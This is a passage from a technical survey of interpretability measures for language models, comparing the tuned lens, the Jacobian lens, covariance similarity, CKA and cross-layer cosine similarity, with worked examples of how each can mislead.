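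Computation of this kind can account for any distance between the translator and the identity. Suppose the later layers add $\sqrt2\,Qh$ to the hidden state, where $Q$ is a random rotation. At $d = 4096$, the best translator at the resulting scale is about 90.5 from the identity. This is the reference value for completely unrelated coordinates, even though the new hidden state still contains the original $h$ unchanged. An update of this size is plausible, since it would make the hidden state about 1.73 times longer, and Oskin measured a growth of 1.74 times over layers 8 to 11 of his small models.

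### Regression on the final hidden state

One could avoid the scale problem by fitting a map to the final hidden state instead of the prediction. *Jump to Conclusions* (Din et al., 2023), which appeared at about the same time as the tuned lens, fitted linear maps between layers by least squares. Belrose and colleagues called the approach relatively similar to theirs and left a comparison for later.

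Write the final state as $h_L = h + U$, where $U$ is the sum of all the remaining updates. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of $h$, the least-squares map with a bias has the matrix

$$M = \mathrm{Cov}(h_L, h)\,\Sigma^{-1} = I + \mathrm{Cov}(U,h)\,\Sigma^{-1}$$

The map differs from the identity by exactly the part of the later updates that a linear function of the current hidden state $h$ can predict. Later layers contribute to this part both when they move a feature and when they compute something new from that feature. The map is the identity only if the later updates are uncorrelated with $h$.

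Least squares determines the scale, but it also counts changes of length that don't affect the unembedding's output. If every final hidden state were three times as long as the earlier one and pointed the same way, $M$ would be $3I$, which is 128 from the identity for $d = 4096$, while a translator could stay at the identity. Unused directions can also add to the distance. When $\Sigma$ has no inverse, several maps fit equally well, and the usual choice is the smallest, which sends unused directions to zero instead of leaving them unchanged. A thousand such directions add 1,000 to the squared distance, so even for a layer that needed no correction, the map would be about 32 from the identity.

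Regression also picks up correlations that the model does not use. Suppose a token's hidden state has a feature for "this text is about France", and the later layers copy the word "Paris" from an earlier token through attention without reading this feature. Texts about France often mention Paris, so the regression still assigns the feature a weight on "Paris". A tuned-lens translator can pick up the same correlation, because it too is fitted to predict the final result from any feature that helps.

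### The Jacobian lens

To exclude such correlations, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, estimate what a change to the hidden state would cause. For a hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, they compute the derivative of the final hidden state at the same position and at every later position $t'$, then average:

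$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The average covers 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. In the copied-word example, changing the France feature does not affect the copying, so the feature has no weight on "Paris" in $J_\ell$.

Gurnee and colleagues describe $J_\ell$ as the principled correction for the logit lens's assumption of shared coordinates. For effects on the same position, $J_\ell = I + \mathbb{E}[\partial U/\partial h]$. If the later layers look up a capital by adding $Bh$, $J_\ell$ is again $I+B$, even though the coordinates haven't changed. The Jacobian lens therefore removes the effect of unused correlations from the map but keeps the effect of later computation.

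The Jacobian lens can also miss computation that a regression would find. Suppose a component of $h$ is always either 0 or 100, and the later layers add 1 to the output whenever that component exceeds 50. A regression gives a slope of 0.01, but the derivative is zero at both 0 and 100, so the Jacobian lens finds no effect.

Averaging over positions also affects the translator's Frobenius distance from the identity. The skip connection contributes the identity only at $t' = t$. If a change to $h$ affected no later token, averaging over 100 positions would give $I/100$, which is 63.4 from the identity at $d = 4096$, while summing would give $I$. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, the reference code sums, although the published formula averages. The normalisation removes this factor, so the predictions are the same either way, but the Frobenius distance changes.

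### Evidence that the tuned lens skips ahead

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, numbering its layers from 0 to 100 by depth. On one prompt, the model has to identify the planet Mars as an intermediate step to reach the answer "red". The Jacobian lens decodes "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increases. The logit lens decodes "Mars" and "red" in the later layers but produces meaningless fragments before layer 58. The tuned lens ranks "red" first from layer 38 onwards.

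A further test used six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the input nor the output, and measured how highly each lens ranked that concept. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets, and the tuned lens did worst of the three lenses. The tuned lens found almost none of the intermediate concepts on the two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break. It is trained to reproduce the model's prediction of that token, so its failure there is weak evidence about coordinates.

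A translator can guess the output without carrying out the model's later reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that early hidden states indicate what kind of token the answer will be, and that the tuned lens then gives the most likely token of that kind. For example, if the hidden state indicates that the answer is a colour, the lens can favour "red". The translator has to depart from the identity to make that guess, so that departure reflects a statistical shortcut to the output.

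In the first third of the model, however, removing the tuned lens's bias made its predictions almost identical to those of the logit lens. The linear part therefore acted almost as the identity, even though the logit lens produces noise at these depths. So a translator matrix can be close to the identity even when the logit lens can't read the layer.

They conclude that the tuned lens ignores the input in these layers. Their test shows that the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from the bias. The input could still influence the prediction through the identity part of the translator, unless the bias has a much larger norm than the hidden states.

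A translator can also act like the identity and still be far from it in Frobenius distance. For each vocabulary item, Gurnee and colleagues compared the direction in $h$ that raises its score under the logit lens with the direction that raises it under the tuned lens. The cosine between them averaged about 0.9 in these early layers. If the translator's departure from the identity is spread evenly over directions, a cosine of 0.9 corresponds to a normalised distance $\lVert A-I\rVert_F/\sqrt d$ of about 0.48, nearly as much as a 29° rotation of every vector. The corresponding directions under the Jacobian lens were almost perpendicular to both. So whether an early layer's map to the output is near the identity depends heavily on which map one fits.

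### What the Jacobian lens does not settle

Gurnee and colleagues found the opposite order when they measured agreement with the model's next-token prediction. The tuned lens was best at every depth, as its training objective suggests, and the Jacobian lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the model. They consider the Jacobian lens's low agreement desirable, since the lens should show what the model is computing before it reaches the output.

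In an informal attempt to replicate the method on GPT-2, the Jacobian lens ranked the model's own top prediction lower than the logit lens did at all 11 tested layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. This agrees with the next-token results on Claude, so it doesn't refute the claim about intermediate concepts, which the attempt did not test. The Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting tokens one to five positions ahead, which is harder to explain.

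The attempt used only 60 test prompts, with lenses fitted on 30 sequences and then on 150. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. The results depended heavily on the details of the fitting. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the average median rank in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, though the lens still did worse in the comparison. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that the reference code skips the first 16 positions because their statistics are atypical.

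A theoretical analysis by Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, helps to explain what the averaging keeps. An average of many derivatives need not resemble any one of them. For a small change along a unit vector $v$, the length of the averaged response is a product of three factors:

$$\lVert Jv\rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

The factor $a$ is the average size of the response in the final hidden states. The coherence factors $\rho_\tau$ and $\rho_c$, each between 0 and 1, are the fractions of the response that remain after averaging over later token positions and over different contexts, respectively. The lens therefore favours directions whose effects are large, persist across tokens (as a document's topic does), and are the same in most contexts.

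A change of coordinates can cancel out in this average. If the later layers move a feature from $u$ to $v$ in half of all contexts and from $u$ to $-v$ in the other half, then $Ju = 0$ even though the feature moves in every context. The J++ lens, which Petrowitsch and colleagues use to find backdoors, reduces this problem by averaging separately over eight clusters of hidden states. It then weights the clusters by how well they reveal intermediate steps on labelled tasks, so the resulting matrix also depends on the choice of tasks.

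The three factors multiply to $\lVert Jv\rVert$ by definition, so the formula holds for any model but does not predict which directions will score highly. To predict this, Ostrow and colleagues assume that many contexts share the same response directions and that the remaining responses overlap little. They tested their predictions on an optimal statistical filter and a toy transformer, both predicting artificial sequences with a known hidden state. Their version of the lens starts from the next token, while Gurnee and colleagues include the current one. Ostrow and colleagues' version therefore leaves out the term in which the skip connection contributes the identity. As a result, the theory explains which directions survive averaging better than it explains how far $J_\ell$ is from $I$.

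Ostrow and colleagues also reject an earlier interpretation of the Jacobian lens as an approximate least-squares map. The two maps coincide when hidden states follow a normal distribution, by Stein's lemma. But real hidden states have heavy tails and a few very large values, so least-squares regression and the Jacobian lens's average derivative can give different matrices for the same layer.

### When direct decoding already works

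A layer where the logit lens already succeeds would be the clearest test of the identity as a reference. If departures from the identity only corrected coordinates, training a translator there should change little. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) provides such a case with models that process images. In these models, a small trained network connects an image encoder to a frozen language model by turning each patch of an image into a vector that the language model processes like a word. GPT-5 judged whether any of a lens's top five words described the patch or was related to the image, and its judgements agreed with people's in 84% of cases.

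The logit lens gave interpretable words for 60–80% of patches at layers 24 and 30 of the language model OLMo-7B. Krojer and colleagues then trained translators on the image positions. They followed the tuned-lens recipe closely, starting the translators at the identity and using weight decay. For OLMo with the image encoder CLIP, the translators helped in early layers but lowered the share of interpretable patches by 31 to 44 percentage points at layers 24–31. The results for four pairs of models, averaged over all layers, were as follows.

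| Language model and image encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B and SigLIP | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| LLaMA3-8B and DINOv2 | 7.2% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2-7B and SigLIP | 10.8% | 7.4% |
| OLMo-7B and CLIP | 34.3% | 25.2% |

At the late layers of OLMo, the translator could have stayed at the identity, which gave more interpretable words, but training moved it away. Departure from the identity is therefore poor evidence that a layer's content was unreadable in the original coordinates. Krojer and colleagues report no translator sizes, so only the changed predictions show that the translators moved, and they may not have moved far. In the France example, a Frobenius distance of 3 from the identity was enough to change the top word.

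The translators may even have matched the final layer's output well, as they were trained to do. The connecting network's training loss counted only the words of the caption, so the model's output at an image position did not have to describe the image. If the final layer predicts an unrelated next word there, a translator that matches it well will score badly on interpretability. This would fit the tuned lens's tendency to skip ahead.

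Poor training is another possibility. The translators were trained on only 1.15 million image positions, under 2% of the number of tokens in the original recipe, and at a learning rate ten times lower. The KL divergence on new images, which the experiment did not include, would separate these explanations. A low value would mean that the translators had lost the image content by matching the model, while a high value would mean that they had fitted badly.

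### What training on the model's own output rules out

In response to the concern that a translator adds something of its own, Belrose and colleagues argue that their training target does not reward it for extracting information that the model has not learned to use. This rules out one serious fault of probes trained on correct answers.

The KL loss trains a translator to match the model's final distribution, which includes the work of all the later layers. If the model's final prediction is "Paris", a translator at an early layer lowers its loss by predicting "Paris" too, whether it converts a component already in the hidden state or computes a new one from "France". The loss therefore discourages predictions that differ from the model's final output, but it doesn't stop a translator from making the final prediction before the model has computed it.

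A translator is also limited by its affine form. It takes only one position's hidden state as input and cannot multiply two features together, so it can reproduce later computation only as far as a linear function of that state predicts the result. The early appearance of "red" suggests that a linear function can still approximate a good deal. Measuring the translator's size cannot show whether it relies on the same features as the model, which is a causal question.

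## Covariance similarity between layers

Covariance similarity is computed directly from the hidden states of a model run on some text, so it needs no training, whereas a translator's size depends partly on how the translator was trained. Belrose and colleagues used covariance similarity as evidence of drift, which they gave as their reason for including a matrix as well as a bias in the translator.

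### How the comparison works

If the hidden states $h$ at a layer have mean $\mu$, their covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[(h-\mu)(h-\mu)^\top\big]$$

The diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ are the variances of the coordinates, and the other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. The eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ are the layer's principal directions, and the eigenvalues are the variances along them. Because the formula subtracts the mean, a constant offset between layers does not affect covariance similarity.

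The Frobenius cosine treats two covariance matrices as long vectors of entries and takes the cosine between them:

$$S = \frac{\langle \Sigma_1,\Sigma_2\rangle_F}{\lVert\Sigma_1\rVert_F\,\lVert\Sigma_2\rVert_F}$$

The numerator multiplies corresponding entries of the two covariance matrices and adds up the products. Tripling every hidden state at one layer multiplies its $\Sigma$ by nine, but the denominator grows by the same factor, so the similarity does not change. Belrose and colleagues chose the cosine for this reason, because the length of the hidden states varies between layers. Scaling some coordinates more than others does change the similarity. If two uncorrelated coordinates both have variance 1 at one layer, and variances of 100 and 1 at another, the similarity is 0.71 even though only the scale of one coordinate has changed.

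Let the first layer have variances $\alpha_i$ along principal directions $u_i$, and the second $\beta_j$ along $v_j$. The numerator is then

$$\langle \Sigma_1,\Sigma_2\rangle_F = \sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\,\beta_j\,(u_i\cdot v_j)^2$$

No term is negative, so $S$ lies between 0 and 1. Each term contains a product of two variances, so a shared direction with 100 times the variance of another counts 10,000 times as much. Rotating the whole stream by the same $Q$ at both layers changes neither $S$ nor the translator's distance from the identity.

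Unrelated layers do not generally have a similarity of 0. If a random rotation separates the principal directions of the two layers, the expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \sqrt{P_1P_2},\qquad P = \frac{(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2}{d\,\lVert\Sigma\rVert_F^2}$$

$P$ is the participation ratio, which ranges from $1/d$, when all the variance lies along one direction, to 1, when every direction has the same variance. The chance level of covariance similarity can therefore be anywhere in that range. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports an average Frobenius cosine of 0.1427 between $W_a^\top W_a$ and $W_b^\top W_b$ for 1,000 pairs of unrelated random matrices the size of an attention head's weights. It also computes a separate baseline weighted by real hidden states, because the uneven variances of the residual stream can make unrelated matrices overlap more.

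### Pythia 12B and its two outlier dimensions

Belrose and colleagues computed $S$ for every pair of layers in Pythia 12B, a model with 36 layers and 5,120 dimensions. Layer 4 introduces two outlier dimensions that dominate the covariance from that layer on. When these two dimensions are removed, similarity falls smoothly as the layers get farther apart. The researchers also report that the final layer's covariance often differs sharply from that of the layers before it, and suggest that the logit lens may therefore misinterpret earlier hidden states.

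A small calculation shows how completely two dimensions can determine the result. Suppose that two layers share two dimensions with a variance of 10,000. The first layer also has a variance of 1 along 500 other dimensions, and the second has a variance of 1 along a different 500. Apart from the two outliers, the layers have no direction in common. The similarity is nevertheless

$$S = \frac{2\times 10{,}000^2}{2\times 10{,}000^2 + 500} \approx 0.999998$$

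Without the outliers, $S$ is 0. Outliers can also make similar layers look different. If both layers use the same 500 unit-variance dimensions but only the later one has the outliers, $S$ is about 0.002, although 500 of the 502 dimensions have not changed. A sharp boundary in the raw comparison may therefore only mark the layer where the outliers appear.

Much weaker outlier dimensions can also make the covariance similarity high. Suppose one shared dimension holds 9% of the variance at each layer, and each layer spreads the other 91% evenly over 2,000 dimensions that the other layer does not use. The similarity is still 0.95. Real layers spread the remaining variance less evenly, which reduces the effect of a single outlier, but a dimension with a modest share of the variance can still account for a large share of the similarity.

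The effect of removing outliers by deleting two coordinates depends on the axes in which the model stores its hidden states. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) drops the top singular direction, which does not depend on the axes, but at a layer without outliers this may remove an ordinary direction. With the top direction removed, the layer 0 embeddings in Pythia 1B have low similarity with every later layer, and some of the later layers form blocks of high similarity. The same pattern appears in a small subset of the model's parameters that predicts the next token from the current one alone. This suggests that the sharp change after layer 0 is part of the basic step from representing the current token to predicting the next.

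### Where the outliers come from

Later work traces many outliers to massive activations, extremely large values at a few coordinates of a few tokens. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), they arise in the feed-forward block of a single layer, and the residual connections carry them through later layers. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that they also appear early and persist in Pythia 160M. When the experimenters removed the residual connections, massive activations still emerged in early layers but largely stopped propagating. Both accounts fit the sudden appearance of outliers at layer 4 of Pythia 12B.

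A massive activation can dominate the covariance even if it occurs at only one token. If a coordinate is 1,000 at the first token of each 2,048-token chunk and 0 elsewhere, its variance is about $1{,}000^2/2{,}048 \approx 488$, which dwarfs that of an ordinary coordinate with a variance of 1. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) similarly proves that a single extremely long token vector makes the largest singular value of a text's token-vector matrix dominate the others. High covariance similarity between two layers may therefore reflect one unusual token per chunk rather than how the layers represent ordinary words.

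Measurements on newer models differ on how concentrated the variance is. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) examined eight LLaMA, Qwen and Mistral models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The coordinate with the most variance held about 9% of the total on average (range 1% to 17%), and the top five coordinates together held about 19%. A separate layer-by-layer analysis in the same paper found that the variance in the middle layers of all eight models lies in essentially one direction. The two results are compatible if that direction is spread over many coordinates.

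When one direction holds nearly all the variance at both layers, the formula for $S$ reduces to $(u_1\cdot v_1)^2$, the squared cosine between the two dominant directions. If the residual stream carries that direction unchanged through the middle layers, the raw similarity between any two of them will be close to 1, even if the rest of the hidden state changes. Chakraborty and colleagues also found that the variance spreads out again towards the output in every model. A sharp change at the final layer could therefore come from the loss of a dominant direction, even if the other directions stay the same.

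*The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* (2026) fits a single set of 16 principal directions to hidden states from all depths of Pythia-160M, after scaling each layer to the same size. These directions capture 79% of the variance in the middle of the network, 52% at the output and 12% at layer 0. The low figure at layer 0 might be because layer 0 has different principal directions from the middle layers, or because it spreads its variance over far more than 16 directions.

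### Changes that leave the covariance the same

Reversing every hidden state, so that $h' = -h$, also reverses the mean. The two minus signs cancel in the product, and the covariance stays the same:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(-h+\mu)(-h+\mu)^\top\big] = \Sigma$$

If every hidden state $h$ becomes $-h$, the covariance similarity is exactly 1, but the unembedding ranks the candidate words in reverse order. With a normalisation that has no learned offset, $\mathrm{norm}(-h) = -\mathrm{norm}(h)$, so every logit changes sign. For example, logits of 3, 1 and −2 for three words give probabilities of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01. After the sign change, the logits are −3, −1 and 2, and the probabilities are about 0.01, 0.05 and 0.95. The map that undoes the change is $-I$, which is farther from the identity than any other orthogonal matrix.

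Reversing any subset of the principal directions does not change the covariance. A layer with $d$ different variances has $2^d$ combinations of reversals, all with a similarity of 1.

Rotation is harder to detect the more equal the variances are. If every direction has the same variance $\sigma^2$, then for any rotation $Q$

$$Q(\sigma^2 I)Q^\top = \sigma^2 I$$

and even a random rotation of the whole space leaves the similarity at 1. In general, a rotation is visible only where it mixes directions of different variance. Suppose it turns every plane by an angle $\theta$, and each plane contains one principal direction with variance $a$ and one with variance $b$, the same two values throughout. Then

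$$S = 1-\frac{(a-b)^2}{a^2+b^2}\,\sin^2\theta$$

Oskin measured a rotation of 29° per layer for concept directions in small models. A rotation of that size gives a similarity of 1 if $a=b$, 0.95 if $a=2b$ and 0.77 if $a=100b$, so the same movement can give very different similarities depending on how the hidden states vary. Removing outliers makes the remaining variances more equal, which corrects one distortion but also makes the measure less sensitive to rotation.

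Rotation may be especially common early in a model. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed the derivative of each layer's output with respect to its input in three large language models. Rotation dominated in the early layers, while the late layers had nearly symmetric derivative matrices, which stretch perpendicular directions without rotating them. These derivatives describe how a layer responds to small changes in its input, so they do not directly measure how the hidden states rotate. Still, if variances in the early layers are fairly equal, covariance similarity could understate drift most there.

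### Smooth drift without a change of coordinates

Covariance similarity can also fall when no information has moved. Suppose each layer adds new information with a variance of 1 along 100 dimensions that no earlier layer has used, and leaves everything else alone. After $j$ layers, the hidden states vary along $100j$ dimensions. For a later layer $k$, the similarity is

$$S_{jk} = \frac{100j}{\sqrt{100j}\,\sqrt{100k}} = \sqrt{\frac{j}{k}}$$

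Layers 9 and 10 have a similarity of 0.95, layers 5 and 10 have 0.71, and layers 1 and 10 have 0.32. The representation drifts smoothly with depth, as it does in Pythia 12B without the outliers, even though every feature keeps its original direction. So the Pythia result alone cannot show how much of the change comes from features changing direction.

Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, tried to separate these explanations in three weather models, GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather. Like text models, these have a residual stream. For each model, they used a year of forecasts to compute the covariance at every grid location, averaged the covariances over locations, and compared the averages at different depths using the Frobenius cosine. In GraphCast, similarity declined gradually with the distance between layers over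 the whole depth of the model. In Aurora and ArchesWeather, it declined gradually within each stage of constant resolution and was low between most stages, because the steps that change the resolution mix the coordinates.

Beylich and colleagues then applied a trained translator to each hidden state and repeated the comparison. The covariances became much more similar, though less so in ArchesWeather. They conclude that most of the original drift was a change of basis, and attribute the remaining differences to nonlinear changes as the model constructs the forecast.

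The way they trained the translators weakens this conclusion. Training minimised the squared distance to the final hidden state, so a translated state is a linear prediction of the final one. At the best fit, with matrix $M$, the final covariance splits into two parts:

$$\Sigma_L = M\Sigma M^\top + R$$

Here $R$ is the covariance of the translator's prediction error. When the prediction is good, $R$ is small and the translated covariance resembles $\Sigma_L$. This can be true even if the later layers are doing linear computation, as in the France example, so the experiment shows that much of the drift is linearly predictable, but not that it is a change of basis.

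### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a widely used measure of similarity between neural networks, has a formula much like that of covariance similarity. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the hidden states of the same tokens at two layers, with one row per token and the mean subtracted from each column. Covariance similarity is the Frobenius cosine between $X^\top X$ and $Y^\top Y$, which have one row and column per dimension. Linear CKA instead uses $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, whose entries are dot products between the hidden states of two tokens, so it measures whether tokens with similar hidden states at one layer also have similar hidden states at the other.

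Rotating one layer replaces $Y$ with $YQ$, and since $YQQ^\top Y^\top = YY^\top$, CKA does not change. This invariance is useful for comparing separately trained models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares 207 pairs of language models from different families, using each word's readout direction from the Jacobian lens, weighted by how strongly real text varies along it. CKA reached 0.91 in late layers, and replacing the Jacobian with the identity lowered it to 0.58. The high CKA is consistent with the paper's claim that models agree "approximately up to a rotation". For drift within a model, however, the rotation is part of what we want to measure, because the unembedding does not rotate with the hidden states.

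The table gives both measures for several changes between two layers, assuming many tokens and a large $d$.

| Change between the layers | Covariance similarity | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Constant shift or uniform scaling | 1 | 1 |
| Sign reversal of every hidden state | 1 | 1 |
| Random rotation, all variances equal | 1 | 1 |
| Random rotation, one direction holds nearly all the variance | Near 0 | 1 |
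| New information doubles the number of equal-variance dimensions | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Hidden states randomly reassigned among tokens | 1 | Near 0 |

The last row is hypothetical, but it shows that covariance similarity does not measure whether a given token has kept its content. Using covariance similarity and CKA together helps in some cases. Low covariance similarity with high CKA indicates a rotation, unless a shared outlier has inflated the CKA. CKA also gives most weight to high-variance directions.

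Another measure that is unaffected by rotation suggests that real layers do more than rotate. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, passed 2,048 web texts through 24 models. For each text, they found the ten others whose hidden states at the last token had the highest cosine similarity with its own. These neighbours changed with depth in every model family they examined. For one text in Llama-3.1-8B, layers 10 and 30 had none of their ten neighbours in common. Rotation alone cannot explain these changes because it preserves all cosines, but a shift, an uneven stretch or new information could.

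### Do translators fail where covariances differ?

Belrose and colleagues also tested drift by using translators on the wrong layer. They took the translator trained on layer $\ell$ of Pythia 12B, applied it to the hidden states of layer $\ell'$, and measured its cross-entropy, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the actual next token. The transfer penalty is the increase over the same translator's cross-entropy on its own layer:

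$$T_{\ell\to\ell'} = \mathrm{CE}(\text{translator } \ell,\ \text{layer } \ell') - \mathrm{CE}(\text{translator } \ell,\ \text{layer } \ell)$$

Most penalties were low, especially between neighbouring layers, so a translator usually works on nearby layers with only a modest loss. Pairs of layers with less similar covariances tended to have larger penalties (Spearman correlation of −0.78). The paper does not specify whether this correlation uses the covariances with or without the two outliers, although the two versions can rank the pairs very differently.

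The penalties were also higher for translators trained on a layer with the outlier dimensions and tested on a layer without them than for the reverse. Covariance similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain this difference, which Belrose and colleagues link to the outliers. A translator may well come to depend on a large component that is always present during training.

The asymmetry may also come from how the penalty is defined. The layers with outliers are also the later ones, whose hidden states contain more information about the next token. Suppose there is no drift, every translator is the identity, and the cross-entropy is 4 at layer 3 and 3 at layer 20. Moving the layer 20 translator to layer 3 then gives a penalty of 1, and moving the layer 3 translator to layer 20 gives a penalty of −1. This matches the observed asymmetry without any effect of outliers. Subtracting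 instead the cross-entropy of the translator trained on the layer being tested would remove this asymmetry, because both cross-entropies would then be measured on the same hidden states.

Distance between layers complicates the correlation itself. Covariance similarity falls with distance, and transfer penalties rise with it. If each depended on distance alone, the Spearman correlation would be −1 even if covariance had no effect on how translators perform. A partial correlation shows what remains after allowing for distance:

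$$\rho_{ST\cdot D} = \frac{\rho_{ST}-\rho_{SD}\,\rho_{TD}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{SD}^2)(1-\rho_{TD}^2)}}$$

Here $S$ is similarity, $T$ the penalty and $D$ the distance in layers. A raw correlation of −0.78 between similarity and the penalty could be due almost entirely to distance, or it could reflect a further link. If distance has a correlation of −0.88 with similarity and 0.88 with the penalty, controlling for distance leaves a correlation near zero. If those correlations are −0.7 and 0.7, it leaves −0.57, which would be good evidence of a link beyond distance.

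The number of pairs also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Thirty-six layers give 1,260 ordered pairs but only 36 sets of hidden states, and neighbouring sets are nearly the same. When Wolfram and Schein tested whether layers at similar relative depths of two models resemble each other, treating all pairs as independent gave a largest p-value of $8\times10^{-7}$ across their model comparisons. Resampling blocks of five by five neighbouring pairs, which preserves the local dependence, raised it to about 0.005, so their result held but with much less certainty.

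Comparing only pairs the same number of layers apart would be a better test of the link in Pythia 12B. If the pairs with less similar covariances still had higher penalties, distance could not be the explanation. One could also intervene by transforming the hidden states of layer $\ell'$ so that their covariance equals that of layer $\ell$, and then applying the translator for layer $\ell$. When both covariances are invertible, the matrices that do this are

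$$C = \Sigma_\ell^{1/2}\,Q\,\Sigma_{\ell'}^{-1/2}$$

with any orthogonal $Q$. Every choice of $Q$ gives a covariance similarity of exactly 1, but the translator's predictions depend on which one we choose. Changing $Q$ to $-Q$ reverses the varying part of every hidden state that the translator receives. Equal covariances are therefore not enough for a translator to transfer.

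## Cosine similarity between the hidden states of different layers

Covariance similarity can be 1 even when every token's hidden state has changed. Layer cosine similarity follows each token instead. If a token has hidden states $h_\ell$ and $h_m$ at two layers, the measure is

$$C_{\ell m} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{h_\ell\cdot h_m}{\lVert h_\ell\rVert\,\lVert h_m\rVert}\right]$$

where the average runs over tokens. With $m = \ell+1$ this is the adjacent-layer cosine, which most studies report. With $m = L$ it is the layer-to-last cosine, which looks more relevant to how far a layer is from the coordinates that the unembedding reads. The centred version subtracts each layer's mean from its hidden states before taking the cosine.

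The table shows how both versions respond to simple changes, assuming that the hidden states at the first layer have a mean of zero.

| Change between the layers | Raw cosine | Centred cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform scaling | 1 | 1 |
| Sign reversal of every hidden state | −1 | −1 |
| Rotation of every vector by 29° | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Random rotation | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Constant shift, perpendicular to the hidden states and equally long | 0.71 | 1 |
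| New information, perpendicular to the hidden states and equally long | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Unlike covariance similarity, cosine similarity detects sign reversals, and it detects rotations regardless of how the variance is distributed. But it does not distinguish rotation from new information. Rotating every vector by 45° gives a cosine of 0.71, and so does adding an orthogonal vector of equal length to each one.

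### Why adjacent layers look alike

Adjacent cosines are high in almost any transformer because of the skip connection. Suppose a layer adds an update $f$ that is perpendicular to $h$, and let $r = \lVert f\rVert/\lVert h\rVert$ be its relative length. Then $h\cdot(h+f) = \lVert h\rVert^2$, and the new state has length $\lVert h\rVert\sqrt{1+r^2}$, so

$$\cos(h,\,h+f) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}$$

When a layer's update is orthogonal to the residual stream and $r$ is the ratio of the update's norm to the stream's, the cosine between the layer's input and output is 0.98 for $r = 0.2$ and still 0.89 for $r = 0.5$. The direction of a short update makes little difference, because for any $r$ below 1 the cosine lies between $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ and 1. A layer with $r = 0.2$ therefore cannot bring it below about 0.98. The cosine between adjacent layers mostly measures the update's length relative to the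 stream.

Small updates add up over many layers. After thirty updates with $r = 0.2$, each perpendicular to everything before it, the cosine between the first and last states is $1.04^{-15}$, or about 0.56. Yet the first state is still present in full, and none of its features has moved to a new direction. More generally, if everything that the layers add after layer $\ell$ is perpendicular to $h_\ell$, then

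$$\cos(h_\ell,\,h_L) = \frac{\lVert h_\ell\rVert}{\lVert h_L\rVert}$$

In that case, the cosine similarity between a layer's hidden state and the final layer's is just the ratio of their norms. It rises towards 1 with depth in any model whose residual stream keeps growing in norm, which can easily look like a gradual approach to the final layer's coordinates.

Hidden states can drift a long way in total even when the cosine similarity between adjacent layers is high. If eight consecutive layers each rotate the hidden state by 11.5° in the same plane and the same direction, every adjacent cosine is about 0.98, but the state after the eighth layer is at about a right angle to the state before the first.

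Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, calculated how similar layers would be on average if every update had the same size and was unrelated to the others. Their measure, effective depth, equals 1 divided by the average CKA similarity over all pairs of layers, including each layer paired with itself. With such updates, a model of $L$ layers has an effective depth of $2L/(L+1)$, which is always below 2. The average similarity is therefore slightly above one half, even though every layer adds something entirely new.

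Gahtan and colleagues measured sixteen models on 10,000 passages of educational web text, averaging the hidden states over each passage. Fifteen had an effective depth below this reference value. OLMo-2 models fell 40–41% short, which for a 32-layer model means an average CKA of about 0.86 instead of 0.52. Accounting for the actual sizes of the updates did not remove the gap, but accounting for their correlations more than removed it. They therefore attribute the extra similarity largely to correlated updates and reject the interpretation that these models waste most of their layers.

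CKA ignores rotation, so effective depth does not itself measure drift. However, cosine similarity reportedly declines with distance between layers in nearly the same way as CKA. A large rigid rotation would lower cosine similarity but not CKA, so the agreement is some evidence against such a rotation, unless a component shared by all tokens keeps cosine similarity high.

Updates can also partly cancel. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) examines cases in Llama where a layer's update partly opposes the previous layer's update for the same token, mostly with a cosine of −0.15 to −0.25. For comparison, updates of adjacent layers taken from different tokens had an average cosine of −0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.033. Partial cancellation keeps the stream slightly closer to its earlier state than perpendicular updates would. For two updates with $r = 0.2$, a cosine of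 −0.2 between them raises the similarity across both layers from 0.962 to 0.969.

### Raw values in OPT and Llama

In *Deja Vu*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured the cosine similarity between the hidden states of adjacent layers in seven sizes of OPT model, using web text from the C4 dataset. It was above 0.95 in all seven. In OPT-175B, the first layer changed the hidden state most, and the similarity was about 0.99 from the second layer onwards. Similarity fell as the distance between layers grew. They attribute the high values to the residual stream having a much larger norm than the updates that layers add to it. If an update is perpendicular to the stream, a cosine of 0.99 means its norm is about 0.14 times that of the stream.

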